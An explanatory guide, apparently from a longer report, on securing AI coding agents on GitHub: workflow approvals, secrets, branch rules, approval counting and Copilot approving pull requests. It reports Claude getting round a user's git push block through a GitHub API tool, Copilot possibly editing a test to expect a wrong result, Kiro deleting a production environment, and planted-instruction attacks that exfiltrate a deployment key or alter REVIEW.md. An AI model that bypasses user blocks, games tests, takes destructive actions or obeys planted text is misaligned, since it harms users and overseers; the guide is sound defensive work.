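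Some teams copy finished work from main into an older release by opening a pull request from main into the release's branch. In this unusual case, the pull request's branch is main itself, and GitHub lets Copilot push to a pull request's branch when someone mentions it there. GitHub's application card presents the ban on pushing to the default branch as a consequence of the single-branch limit, but here the two rules conflict. GitHub still stated the ban in November 2026, so the push should fail.

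The last hard case is a second tool that can write to the repository. Programs can add commits to a branch through GitHub's API without running `git push`. *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web for a bit* (2026), from the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, describes how this happened to one of the company's engineers in June 2026. The engineer's settings forbade Claude to run `git push`. Claude reported that the command was blocked and that it had pushed the changes with a GitHub tool instead. The engineer hadn't installed this tool, which appeared to come with the session.

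Claude got around the engineer's own block here, not Anthropic's branch limit, and there is no sign that the push went to the wrong branch. The case matters because Anthropic describes a branch check only for `git push`, while for API requests it describes a check on the repository. If those requests have no branch check, Claude's built-in tools could write to branches that a `git push` from the same session couldn't.

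Branch protection would cover this gap, because GitHub also applies a branch's rules to commits that arrive through the API. But Claude acts as the user, so if the shop lets its lead developer bypass the rules on main, GitHub will probably let Claude bypass them too when it works for that developer.

Copilot can also use GitHub's MCP server, which gives the model access to issues and past pull requests. The server is on by default and covers only the task's repository. Administrators can widen its access and store secrets for Copilot to use in its sessions. Suppose the shop wants Copilot to look things up in the website repository, and an administrator supplies a GitHub token that can both read and write there. GitHub's single-branch limit applies only to credentials it issues to Copilot, so it wouldn't cover this token. Anyone who could steer Copilot with a planted instruction might then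 change the website, so the administrator should supply a read-only token.

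## Human approval before automated workflows run

The single-branch limit keeps Copilot's code off the default branch, but workflows can run that code while it is still on a side branch. A workflow that tests a change usually has to execute it. In its guidance on securing workflows, GitHub describes build and test systems as offering "remote code execution as a service".

Running a proposed change can be as dangerous as merging it. After the shop merges the invoice fix, the code runs on the shop's servers with access to real orders. Before that, it runs on a test machine, where the harm it can do depends on the workflow's credentials. If one line in a test file sends out the deployment key, as in section 1, whoever receives the key can replace the whole website.

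That line can also be outside the invoice code and the tests. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, a guide from November 2026, gives the example of `make test`, a common command that follows the instructions in a file called a Makefile, so anyone who edits the Makefile can change what the command does. Installing a project's libraries can also run code that came with the pull request.

A change can also make the tests worthless. If Copilot's date code fails a test, Copilot could edit the test to expect the wrong date. Running the edited test is harmless, but passing it doesn't show that the code works, and only a person who reads the change is likely to notice.

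### What a workflow run can access

Each job in a workflow can use an access token called `GITHUB_TOKEN`. Read permission lets the job fetch the repository's code, and write permission also lets it change the repository. Administrators set the default permissions, and a workflow file can raise them for a particular job. GitHub recommends a default that only lets jobs read the code. Secrets are separate from this token, and a workflow file refers to the ones it needs by name.

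When someone opens a pull request, GitHub makes a temporary merge commit that combines the proposed change with the target branch. Workflows that run on the ordinary `pull_request` event test this combined version, and GitHub also takes the workflow file from it. So if the pull request changes the workflow file, GitHub runs the changed file before anyone has accepted it.

If the pull request comes from a branch in the same repository, its workflows can use the repository's secrets, and their token can have write permission. GitHub trusts these runs because only people with write access can push a branch there. GitHub warns in its security guidance that anyone with write access can in effect read every secret configured in the repository. It tries to hide secrets in run logs, but it mostly looks for the exact value, so a secret that a workflow encodes before printing may get past the filter.

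If a pull request comes from an outsider's fork, GitHub gives the run a read-only token and withholds the other secrets. Even if the outsider rewrites the workflow file to print the deployment key, the run won't have access to it. GitHub may also make the run wait for a maintainer's approval. GitHub (2021) introduced this feature to help maintainers deal with bad actors. According to GitHub's guide, the approval is meant to prevent people from abusing GitHub's computers.

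### How GitHub treats Copilot

Copilot's branch is in the shop's own repository, so its workflows would normally run with a colleague's privileges. Instead, GitHub runs them only after someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows" on the pull request. In its March 2026 announcement, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, GitHub explains that it treats Copilot "like an outside contributor in an open source project".

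Copilot's workflow runs need approval, as an outside contributor's do, but they seem to keep the privileges of a colleague's runs, so approval only determines whether they start. GitHub warns in its settings documentation that running Copilot's code without approval may give the code write access to the repository or expose the repository's secrets. Neither could ordinarily happen with a run from a fork.

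| Pull request from | Token | Repository secrets | Waits for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's branch | Can have write permission | Available | Not by default |
| An outsider's fork of a public repository | Read-only | Withheld | Sometimes |
| Copilot's branch | Apparently the same as a colleague's | Apparently available | Yes, by default |

A maintainer's approval therefore matters much more for Copilot than for a stranger's fork, because carelessly approving Copilot's run may expose the deployment key rather than just waste some computing time.

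GitHub treats Dependabot, its bot for updating a project's libraries, differently from Copilot. According to *Permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN*, a GitHub reference page from July 2025, workflows triggered by Dependabot's pull requests run as if the requests came from a fork, with a read-only token and no access to secrets. Applying the same limits to Copilot would protect the secrets even if nobody read the change, but tests that need a secret, such as a password for a private store of libraries, would fail.

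Each approval covers only the workflow runs waiting at the time. If Copilot pushes another commit to the pull request, the workflows for that commit wait for a new approval. This is tedious, but a single approval for the whole pull request would be easy to exploit. An attacker who could steer Copilot with planted instructions might have it push harmless code first, then harmful code after the approval.

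The developer who requested the work can also approve the run, since approval requires only write access. This is less of a weakness than it seems, because a colleague who wanted to steal the deployment key could already push their own workflow to do it. The approval is meant to catch code that nobody has read, and the requester can read it as well as anyone else.

The approval requirement also doesn't guarantee that the tests run. If nobody clicks the approval button and the shop's rules don't require passing tests, someone can merge the invoice fix untested. Pull requests from GitHub's workflow bot, `github-actions[bot]`, used to start no test workflows. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) reports that people sometimes merged them by accident without any tests. Since June 2026, these pull requests have had the same approval button as Copilot's.

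### What to read before clicking

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, as of September 2026, tells reviewers to inspect the proposed changes and decide whether they are comfortable running workflows on them. The workflow files are the best place to start, because a change there can give a job new secrets or a more powerful token. The invoice fix should not need to change those files, so if it does, the developer should find out why before running anything.

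TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026), which covers a related GitHub feature, suggests checking who started the run, what changed in the workflow folder, which permissions the workflow requests, and whether it downloads or runs unfamiliar code. It also advises against approving unclear cases just to clear the queue.

After checking the workflow files, the reviewer looks at the other files that can run code during a test, such as build scripts, the list of libraries, the test settings and the tests themselves. In the invoice fix, a new test that compares two dates is easy to accept, but a test that opens a network connection or reads the machine's environment variables, where workflows often put secrets, needs an explanation.

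This reading can be quicker than a full review because the reviewer only needs to decide whether the code is safe to run. The tests may later show whether the German invoices are right. But a quick reading isn't enough if the change replaces hundreds of lines in the list of libraries.

### Switching the approval off

In March 2026, GitHub gave repository administrators a setting to skip the approval, so that workflows start as soon as Copilot pushes. GitHub acknowledged in its announcement that waiting for a person slows down "finding out if tests pass". Approval was still required by default in November.

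Teams that give Copilot many tasks have the strongest case for switching off the approval requirement. Suppose a developer assigns ten bugs before going home. The next morning there are ten pull requests, but no workflows have run on them. The developer approves the workflows for each one, waits for the results and asks Copilot to fix the four changes that failed. When Copilot pushes again, those four pull requests need another approval. Without the requirement, the developer could have started the day with the first results.

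GitHub's developers have run into this problem in gh-aw, the project behind GitHub Agentic Workflows. In June 2026, an automated report in the project found that five workflows kept stopping for approval on Copilot's branches. On one branch, Copilot pushed three times in a row without getting any results. The report counted 15 of 50 "sessions" in the first half of June as waiting for approval and described Copilot as pushing changes blindly.

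The figure of 15 probably overstates how often this happened. The report attributes five of these sessions to a single push, which suggests that it counted each waiting workflow separately. The 15 may therefore come from only a few pushes. The report also relied on each session's final status, without detailed logs. Still, it shows that the approval requirement was delaying work on GitHub's own project three months after GitHub introduced the setting to remove it.

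"Blindly" is also too strong, because Copilot can run tests on its own machine. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026), Copilot automatically runs a project's tests and linter, a program that checks code for common mistakes, and tries to fix any problems before it requests a review. For a simple project, these checks may find most of the problems the workflows would. They help less if the tests need a secret that Copilot doesn't have or have to run on several operating systems.

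The gh-aw report proposed automatically approving all workflows on Copilot's branches. One of the five workflows is called "Doc Build - Deploy", which suggests it can publish the project's documentation. Somebody should check what credentials it has before letting unreviewed code run in it.

Some users suggest a riskier way to avoid the approval click: starting the tests with a different event, `pull_request_target`. For this event, GitHub takes the workflow file from the default branch and gives the run access to secrets, even if the pull request comes from a stranger's fork. This is safe for a workflow that only adds a label, because it doesn't execute the proposed code. A test workflow has to fetch and execute that code, so it would run a stranger's code with access to the repository's secrets. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", and according to GitHub's guide, it has led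 to several attacks on software projects.

GitHub has made this mistake harder to make. Its standard component for fetching code now won't fetch a fork's code in such a run unless the workflow explicitly allows it. GitHub also scheduled a default block on the event in public repositories for 2 December 2026. But the block doesn't apply to private repositories, and the component's check covers only forks, so it doesn't cover Copilot's branches. For a team that wants Copilot's tests to start immediately, the official setting is a better choice because it at least doesn't change how workflows handle contributions from strangers.

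Even with the approval off, GitHub may still hold a potentially malicious run in a public repository until someone with write access approves it in a signed-in browser session, under a change announced in July (GitHub, 2026). GitHub added this check because attackers were using stolen credentials to push workflows that steal more credentials. TechRepublic points out that GitHub hasn't disclosed how it picks these runs or how often it gets them wrong, so teams can't rely on the check to replace the approval.

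### Two repositories, two answers

Whether it is safe to switch the approval off depends on what the workflows can access. Suppose the shop keeps its date-formatting code in a small repository called "dates". The tests format a few sample dates and check the results. They need no secrets, and they run on a temporary machine that GitHub provides.

If a team lets workflows run without approval, the main risk is misuse of the workflow's `GITHUB_TOKEN`. Suppose the token has write permission, and a planted instruction gets Copilot to add a line to a test. When the workflow runs the test, that line can use the token to push a commit to another branch. Copilot's single-branch limit doesn't prevent this, because it applies to Copilot's own credentials, not the workflow's token. If main is unprotected, the commit can go there too.

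Making the token read-only by default stops an altered test from doing this, but not an altered workflow file. GitHub reminds administrators that developers can set their own permissions in workflow files. Because GitHub runs the proposed version of the file, Copilot's pull request could restore the job's write permission. The shop should also protect main with a ruleset that the workflow's token can't bypass.

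The shop should also check that the repository has no secrets. Even if its tests don't use any, an altered workflow file could reference any secret available to the repository, including one the company shares across all its repositories. If the repository has no secrets, the token is read-only and main is protected, the shop can reasonably switch off the approval. The worst likely result is a damaged side branch, and the developers get their test results sooner.

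In the invoice repository, by contrast, the test job also puts a preview of the site online, using a deployment key that the shop stored as an ordinary repository secret. If Copilot's code runs there without approval, an altered test can read the key and send it to an outside server. GitHub (2026) acknowledged in its March security plan that its workflow machines allow unrestricted outbound connections. Copilot's own machine has a firewall by default, so its code may be less confined in the shop's tests than in the session where Copilot wrote it.

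The first improvement is to split the job into a test job and a deployment job, and give the key only to the deployment job. An altered test then can't read the key. But an altered workflow file could still give the test job access to the key, because any workflow in the repository can refer to an ordinary repository secret.

The shop can prevent this by moving the key into an environment, as in section 3, and either requiring a chosen reviewer to approve each job that uses it or allowing only certain branches to use it. The shop sets these rules outside the workflow file, so a pull request can't change them. It also has to delete the old copy of the key from the repository's ordinary secrets, because an altered workflow could still use that copy.

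With this arrangement, the shop could let Copilot's tests start automatically and still require a person to approve each preview. That person would have to read the code first, because the preview job runs it with the key. The branch rule also needs testing, because GitHub changed how it applies these rules to pull requests in December 2025. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), one aim was to prevent user-supplied code from running unexpectedly with an environment's secrets.

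Environments offer less protection if the shop runs workflows on its own machines. GitHub's temporary machines start clean for each job, but the shop's own may keep files and programs from one job to the next. An altered test could leave behind a program that takes the key from a later deployment job. The shop should keep the approval on for any repository whose workflows run on its own machines.

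Code owners, which GitHub recommends for workflow files, don't protect the secrets from a bad workflow's first run either. The shop can keep the workflow out of main by requiring a security engineer's approval before anyone merges a change to those files, but GitHub runs the proposed version before the merge.

GitHub has been developing more direct controls. In June 2026, it released a preview of rules on who can trigger workflows, which can name Copilot (GitHub, 2026). The shop could let Copilot trigger workflows in the dates repository but not in the invoice repository. In its March plan, GitHub also described "scoped secrets", which an administrator could tie to a particular workflow so that an altered version wouldn't receive them. It aimed to preview them within three to six months. Scoped secrets would fix the weakness in the invoice repository without anyone having to read every change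 first.

### The Amazon Q release of July 2025

AWS, Amazon's cloud company, makes an AI coding assistant called Amazon Q Developer. AWS develops one version, an extension for the code editor VS Code, in a public GitHub repository. In July 2025, AWS discovered that an attacker had put malicious code into a release of the extension.

AWS's build service, CodeBuild, can build and test pull requests without anyone's approval, and it keeps an access token for the repository on the build machine. AWS (2025) explains that code in a pull request could copy the machine's memory during the build and find the token there. An attacker used this technique to take the tokens for two of AWS's repositories.

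According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an attacker used a token with excessive permissions to commit malicious code directly to the extension's repository, and the code automatically became part of version 1.84.0. The code reached users, but a syntax error prevented it from running. AWS revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

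A coding agent's pull request could expose a token in the same way, though AWS doesn't report that an agent helped steal this one. Building the attacker's original pull request was enough to expose the token, so nobody had to merge it. Approval before the build would have given someone a chance to notice the code. A read-only token would have been more reliable protection, because it couldn't have changed the repository even if a reviewer had missed the danger.

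AWS has since made it harder to copy the memory of a build machine, but it still advises against automatically building pull requests from untrusted people, because the code in a build can access anything the build environment can. It also tells customers to remove write permission from build tokens unless they need it.

GitHub's approval button would not have stopped this build, because it controls only GitHub Actions, and CodeBuild starts its own builds when GitHub notifies it of a change. If the shop uses a service like this, Copilot's code may run there immediately, even if the GitHub workflows are waiting for approval. CodeBuild lets customers limit pull request builds to a list of trusted accounts, so the shop would have to leave Copilot's account off that list.

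Such a list can contain mistakes. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (January 2026) described an error in the filters of four AWS repositories. The filters were "unanchored", meaning that they accepted any account number containing a trusted one, instead of requiring an exact match. Researchers from the security company Wiz obtained an account number that passed the filter and showed that they could commit code to one of the repositories. They reported the problem to AWS, which found no sign that anyone else had used it.

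### Other companies' agents

For other agents, whether workflows wait for approval depends mainly on the credential used to open the pull request. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* says that if a workflow opens or updates a pull request with its own `GITHUB_TOKEN`, the resulting runs wait for approval. If it uses a person's access token or a separate app's token, the runs can start immediately.

The approval requirement affects Anthropic's and OpenAI's GitHub actions, which run Claude and Codex inside a customer's workflows. If a workflow uses its `GITHUB_TOKEN` to open a pull request with Claude's code, someone has to approve the tests before they run. If a developer replaces that token with their own to avoid the wait, the tests run without approval. The customer's Copilot settings do not change this.

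Claude Code on the web acts as the user, so GitHub should treat its pull requests like the user's own and start workflows without asking for approval. The same probably applies to Codex when a user opens a pull request from a finished task, and to Mistral's agent, which records the user as the author. In practice, these products rely on the customer's GitHub settings to control workflow runs.

Running workflows without a separate approval is easiest to defend when the user reads the change before opening the pull request, as both Anthropic and OpenAI allow. The user then has the same chance to spot a changed workflow file as a developer who approves Copilot's workflow runs. But if the user turns on Claude's auto-fix feature, Claude can push more commits after the pull request is open, and workflows may run on each one before the user has seen it.

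GitHub's new rules on who can trigger workflows are also less useful here. The shop can name Copilot in a rule because Copilot has its own account, but it can't block Claude without also blocking the developer whose account Claude uses. For agents that use a developer's account, read-only tokens and protected environments are more dependable because they apply no matter who wrote the code.

A team can check whether an agent's pull requests need approval before workflows run by having the agent change one word of a text file and open a pull request, in a test repository with a harmless workflow and no secrets. If the workflow starts without approval, the team should assume that the agent's code will also run in its real repositories before anyone has read it.

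## Whose approval counts on an agent's pull request

The developer who gives Copilot a task can approve the workflow runs that test the result. But if the repository requires approvals before a merge, that developer's approval of Copilot's pull request doesn't count.

The rule protects the separation of duties, the principle that the same person shouldn't both write a change and approve it. Companies apply this principle to money when they don't let the employee who enters a payment authorize it. In software, a second person may notice a mistake that the author missed. The separation also means that a dishonest developer needs an accomplice, or at least an inattentive colleague, to get harmful code into the product.

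When people write the code themselves, they can't approve their own pull requests, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. If Ana, a developer at the shop, writes the invoice fix herself and main requires one approval, she needs a colleague such as Ben to approve it.

When Ana gives the same task to Copilot, Copilot is the author, so the author rule doesn't apply to her. Without a further rule, she could approve the change herself, which is the loophole described in section 1.

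Ana and Copilot are a poor substitute for two people, because Copilot mostly does what Ana asks. She might well catch Copilot's mistakes, since she didn't write the code. But she would probably miss her own, such as a wrong idea of which customers need British dates, because Copilot worked from her description. And if she were dishonest, she could tell Copilot exactly what to write and then approve it.

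### GitHub's two rules

On GitHub, Copilot can't approve its own pull request, because it is the author. The requester's approval doesn't count toward the required number of approvals, so, as GitHub put it in September 2026, "another reviewer must approve the pull request".

GitHub has worded the second rule in two ways. On 23 July 2025, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* still said that requesters wouldn't be able to approve the pull request. A week later, GitHub said that they could approve it but that their approval wouldn't count, which was still the rule in 2026. Other pages kept the older wording, including Microsoft's training unit and, as of July 2026, GitHub's general page on approvals.

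Both versions stop Ana from meeting the requirement alone. Only the newer one lets her approve the pull request, but her approval doesn't count toward the requirement. A colleague might mistake it for the approval the shop needs, though GitHub would still block the merge until someone else approved.

GitHub has also broadened its description of the rule. In July 2025, it described the rule as covering people who had assigned an issue to Copilot. By May 2026, the description covered anyone who asks Copilot to create a pull request, which should include people who start from the agents panel.

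The rule only changes how GitHub counts approvals. If the shop doesn't require any on main, Ana can still merge Copilot's invoice fix herself.

### Ana asks and Ben reviews

Suppose Ana asks Copilot for the invoice fix, and Ben and a third developer, Carla, can review it. The table shows whether the pull request has enough approvals, depending on how many the shop requires.

| Who has approved | Approvals that count | One required | Two required |
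|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | No | No |
| Ben | 1 | Yes | No |
| Ana and Ben | 1 | Yes | No |
| Ben and Carla | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The results would be the same if Ana had written the code herself, except that she couldn't have left an approval at all. So a team that starts using Copilot still needs the same number of people for each change.

A pull request from Copilot may get fewer readers than one from Ana. Ana knows what is in the code she writes, so Ben is the second person to look at it. When Copilot writes the code, Ben may be the only person who has read it, because no rule requires Ana to read it before he approves. The shop could require two approvals to get a second reader, but this branch rule would also apply to changes people write by hand.

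The rule also excludes only the person who started Copilot, who may not be the person who decided what it should do. If Ana writes a detailed issue and Ben assigns it to Copilot, Ben is the requester, so Ana's approval counts even though Copilot built what she described. A dishonest Ana would still need Ben's help or carelessness, but she is less likely than another reviewer to notice an honest mistake in her own description.

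### When the rule doesn't fit

In a repository with one developer, nobody can give an approval that counts. If Ana's personal project requires one approval, Copilot's pull request will never get it. She can still merge, because GitHub lets repository owners and administrators merge a pull request without an approving review. This also applies in larger teams, so if Ana is an administrator of the shop's repository, the requester rule may delay her merge without preventing it.

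A reviewer can also become a co-author, because GitHub invites people to push their own commits to Copilot's branch. Suppose Ben notices that Copilot left out the German invoices, adds 40 lines himself and approves the pull request. He is neither its author nor the person who asked for it, so his approval should count even if nobody else has read his 40 lines.

GitHub has an optional branch rule for this, "Require approval of the most recent reviewable push", which requires someone other than the person who made the last push to approve it. With this rule on, Ben's approval isn't enough after he adds his commits, and Carla has to approve them.

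If Ana and Ben are the shop's only developers, neither can now give the required approval, because Ana's doesn't count and Ben made the last push. Ben might avoid this by mentioning @copilot and asking it to write the 40 lines, so that Copilot makes the last push. GitHub doesn't explain whether it would treat Ben as the person behind that push. If it doesn't, Ben can approve lines he asked Copilot to write, even though he couldn't approve the same lines if he had pushed them himself.

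Code can also change after someone has approved it. Suppose Ben approves the invoice fix in the morning, and in the afternoon Ana asks Copilot for one more change. GitHub can dismiss Ben's approval when the new commit arrives, but only if the shop has turned on that setting for stale reviews. Otherwise his approval may still count, even though he hasn't seen the new code. This can happen with any pull request, but with Copilot a one-line comment can add a lot of code.

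Since March 2026, Copilot has also been able to push to pull requests that people created. If Ana opens a pull request and asks Copilot to help with it, the author rule already stops her from approving it. If she asks Copilot to add something to Ben's pull request, Ben can't approve it, but Ana's approval would seem to count, even for the part she asked for. She isn't the author, and the requester rule, as GitHub words it, covers pull requests that Copilot creates.

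This is less serious than it looks if Ben reads what Copilot added to his branch, because two people then know that code. If he doesn't, Ana has both requested and approved the code. Until GitHub documents this case, it is sensible for anyone who has asked Copilot for a change to leave the approval to someone else.

The requester's approval doesn't count toward the required number, but GitHub doesn't say whether it can satisfy the separate requirement for a code owner's approval. If Ana is the only code owner for the billing files and asks Copilot to change them, either she can give the required code owner approval for her own request or nobody can. The shop can avoid both problems by naming a second code owner.

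### Agents other than Copilot

For other agents, the result depends on whose name is on the pull request. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) examined millions of public pull requests and found that the account name alone didn't reliably show whether an agent had opened one, because some agents post under the user's login and others under a bot account.

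Agents that post as the user need no special approval rule. If Ana has Claude Code on the web or Mistral's agent write the invoice fix, she is the author of the pull request, so GitHub doesn't let her approve it. This arrangement handles approvals well, though it makes her work harder to tell from the agent's.

GitHub documents the requester rule only for Copilot, so the rule may not cover other agents that have their own bot accounts, such as Cognition's Devin. If Ana asks Devin for a change and Devin's bot opens the pull request, her approval may count like anyone else's. The same applies to a workflow that runs Claude or Codex and opens the pull request with its own `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which makes GitHub's workflow bot the author.

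A team can test whether the requester rule covers an agent by requiring one approval in a test repository, asking the agent for a harmless change, and having the same person approve it. If GitHub then allows the merge without an administrator's override, the rule doesn't cover that agent. Requiring two approvals would ensure that someone other than the requester approves the agent's changes, but every change that a person writes would also need an extra reviewer.

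### Copilot as an approver

Copilot code review, the separate feature mentioned in section 1, reads pull requests and comments on them. In July 2026, GitHub still stated that it always leaves a comment, never an approval, and that its reviews don't count toward required approvals.

On 1 September 2026, GitHub began a public preview of a feature that lets Copilot submit approvals that count toward the required number, if an administrator turns it on. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, every review now also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but the assessment alone doesn't affect merging. The approval feature was still in preview in October.

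Approvals are off by default, and administrators control them at three levels:

- An enterprise can keep them off everywhere or let its organizations decide.
- An organization can turn them on or off for all its repositories, turn them on for some, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators.
- A repository's administrators can turn them on or off and choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

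New commits cancel Copilot's approval. GitHub compares this to how it treats a human reviewer's approval, but it doesn't mention an extra setting that a team must turn on for Copilot's approval to be cancelled. Someone can then request another review, but GitHub says Copilot starts one automatically only if the author's settings or a ruleset turns on automatic reviews of new pushes.

If the shop requires one approval and turns the feature on, Ana can write a change, get Copilot's approval and merge it without anyone else needing to see it. If the shop requires two approvals, Copilot can give one and Ben the other. Requiring two is much safer because Copilot's review is then added to Ben's instead of replacing it.

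Ana also has some influence over the review. When she requests it, she can choose "Lite" or the more thorough "Balanced" effort level, and GitHub doesn't mention a minimum level for an approval. If she doesn't like the first review, she can ask for another. A model can reach different conclusions on the same code, so she might eventually get an approval by asking repeatedly, which Ben would notice if he were the reviewer.

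More worryingly, a pull request can change the instructions for its own review. Teams can store review guidance in files such as `REVIEW.md` or `AGENTS.md`, and Copilot reads the version on the branch under review rather than the accepted version on main. GitHub does this so that developers can test new guidance before merging it.

An attacker could exploit this by planting text that leads a coding agent to add a line to `REVIEW.md` that tells the reviewer the new payment code has already passed a security audit. The reviewer might ignore the line, but the shop shouldn't depend on that. It should exclude all instruction files from the paths Copilot may approve. It should also test whether an excluded file blocks approval when the same pull request changes a permitted file. GitHub's announcement doesn't describe that case, and the restriction would be of little use if Copilot could still approve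 the pull request.

### Whether Copilot may approve Copilot's work

With approvals turned on, one Copilot product could write a change and the other could approve it. Ana would ask the cloud agent for the invoice fix, Copilot code review would approve it, and Ana would merge it. Her approval still wouldn't count under the requester rule, but she would no longer need Ben's.

GitHub's documentation doesn't establish whether Copilot code review can approve the cloud agent's pull requests. Copilot code review can review them, and in late August 2026, days before the preview began, GitHub began giving them full automatic reviews instead of a limited version. GitHub's October page on code review explains who pays for these reviews, but its section on approvals doesn't specify whether it covers the agent's pull requests.

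The rule that authors can't approve their own pull requests might not stop Copilot's reviewer from approving the cloud agent's work. The reviewer has its own account, `copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot]`, so GitHub may not treat it as the author. But GitHub could have added a specific block without documenting it. The shop can check in a test repository by turning approvals on, having the cloud agent correct a spelling mistake, and requesting a review. If Copilot doesn't approve, it may have found a problem with the change rather than been blocked, so it would help to try several changes that are plainly correct.

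Even if GitHub allows it, an approval from Copilot code review would add less than Ben's because it would partly repeat an earlier check. According to GitHub, the cloud agent by default gets a second opinion from Copilot code review and tries to fix any problems the review finds before finishing the pull request.

Copilot already reviews many of its own pull requests. In public data from January 2024 to April 2026, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found about 174,000 cases in which an AI product had reviewed a Copilot pull request, and Copilot was the reviewer in 95.7% of them. These reviews came before the preview, so none could count as an approval. People may also have reviewed the same pull requests.

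The study found no sign that Copilot reviews its own pull requests more leniently. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those by other agents. But the pull requests in the two groups may have differed in size, language and many other ways, and the number of comments doesn't show whether Copilot found the serious problems. An author and a reviewer built on related models may overlook the same mistake. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb couldn't test for this, because the data didn't show which models were involved or which pull requests had real defects. They propose planting known defects in realistic pull requests and comparing how many each reviewer finds.

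### For and against machine approvals

Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, an article for the German site KIberblick, argues both for and against letting Copilot approve pull requests. He describes three situations in which its approvals would help. A lone developer has so far had to turn off required approvals or get around them, and a machine's review is better than none. A team that gets thirty routine library updates a week may have someone who approves them all without looking. A team spread over three continents sometimes waits a day for someone to approve a one-line change.

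The time-zone argument is the most convincing, at least for small changes to harmless files. A lone developer gains less than it seems from letting Copilot's approval count, because Copilot can review the code either way. Counting the approval only makes the developer wait for a favorable review before merging, which is a useful discipline but doesn't replace review by another person.

Cornelißen himself raises a problem with the argument about library updates. Copilot code review skips dependency files, which list the libraries a project uses, along with log files and SVG images. A routine library update often changes little besides dependency files, and an attacker might edit those same files to swap a familiar library for a malicious one with a similar name. Cornelißen recommends testing whether Copilot would approve a pull request that contains only skipped files, because GitHub doesn't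 explain this. Until a team has tested it, the team should keep dependency files out of the paths Copilot may approve.

His main objection concerns promises a company has made to others. Many companies commit themselves, in a customer contract, a certification or an internal policy, to the "four-eyes principle", under which two people must see every change. They often use required approvals to fulfil this commitment. But GitHub only counts approvals, so if Copilot supplies the one the company requires, GitHub will treat the requirement as met even though only one person has seen the change.

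Whether this breaks the promise depends on its wording. "An approval" might include Copilot's, but "a second developer" almost certainly doesn't. Cornelißen advises companies to settle the question with whoever made the commitment, and with their auditor if they have one, before turning the feature on. That seems right, because the developers who would benefit from faster approvals may not know what the sales department has signed.

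He suggests letting Copilot approve changes to documentation, tests and translations, but not to login code, payment code or dependency files. Including tests is doubtful, because a changed test can hide a mistake or run harmful code (section 4).

GitHub warns that Copilot will miss some problems, and it tells customers to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review. This is hard to reconcile with letting Copilot's approval be the only one. The most charitable reading is that GitHub leaves the decision to customers, but they can't make it well without knowing how often Copilot approves a change it should have stopped, and GitHub's pages on the feature give no figures for this.

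### What the CodeRabbit study measures

The closest large study covers a different product and question. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) looked at how developers in 239 public repositories responded to pull request comments from CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, up to September 2025. Of 31,073 comments that received a reply, developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%. The remaining 7.3% started a discussion among the developers.

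In 42% of the rejections, the comment was valid but the developer preferred another approach or had deliberately chosen a simple solution. The other 58% were false alarms, repeated something already dealt with, or fell outside the purpose of the pull request. So about a third of all comments with replies were invalid. The share that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month.

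Even as a measure of comments, the 56.3% may be too high. CodeRabbit left 332,693 comments in these repositories, and Lin and colleagues excluded the roughly nine in ten that nobody answered. A developer who agrees with a comment may just fix the code, while one who disagrees has more reason to write back. The researchers labelled 297 comments by hand and used a model, GPT-5.1, for the rest. They told it to count any reply that fitted neither of the other categories as a rejection, which may have raised the figure further.

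The more important problem for approvals is that the study doesn't measure how often CodeRabbit misses real defects, which a team relying on approvals needs to know. It measures how often CodeRabbit flagged something that developers didn't want to change. A reviewer that never commented would have no rejected comments, but it would approve everything. One that raised many false alarms might still rarely let a bad change through.

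The 56% figure therefore doesn't measure how often Copilot's approvals are wrong, and a higher acceptance rate for its comments wouldn't show that its approvals are reliable. A team could get more relevant evidence by leaving Copilot's approvals off for a few months and checking whether people later found defects in the pull requests that Copilot assessed as ready. This is possible because every review includes the assessment, even when approvals are off. The check would miss defects that nobody noticed, but it would at least test the decision the team is thinking of handing over.

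### The AWS outage of December 2025

A reported AWS outage shows what can happen when an agent works without a second approver. In December 2025, an AWS service failed after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire.

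According to The Decoder, the newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval before making the changes, although AWS would normally require one.

Amazon published a reply disputing the report. It attributed the outage to "user error", saying that someone had misconfigured a role's access permissions, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It described the event as extremely limited. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro by default requests authorization before acting.

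The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts of the December outage differ mostly over what to blame. Amazon doesn't deny in its reply that Kiro was involved, and the safeguards it added afterwards include "mandatory peer review for production access", which fits the report that no second person had to approve the changes. Amazon is probably right that an engineer with the same permissions could have caused the outage by hand. But an engineer might have hesitated before deleting a whole environment, and a colleague who had to approve the deletion could have asked why it was necessary.

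GitHub's requester rule wouldn't have helped here because, by these accounts, Kiro was changing a running system rather than proposing code in a pull request. If the shop gives an agent a developer's credentials for its web servers, the agent can take down the website without Ben's approval. The shop would have to require a second person's approval for changes to the servers too.

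## Draft pull requests and the human decision to merge

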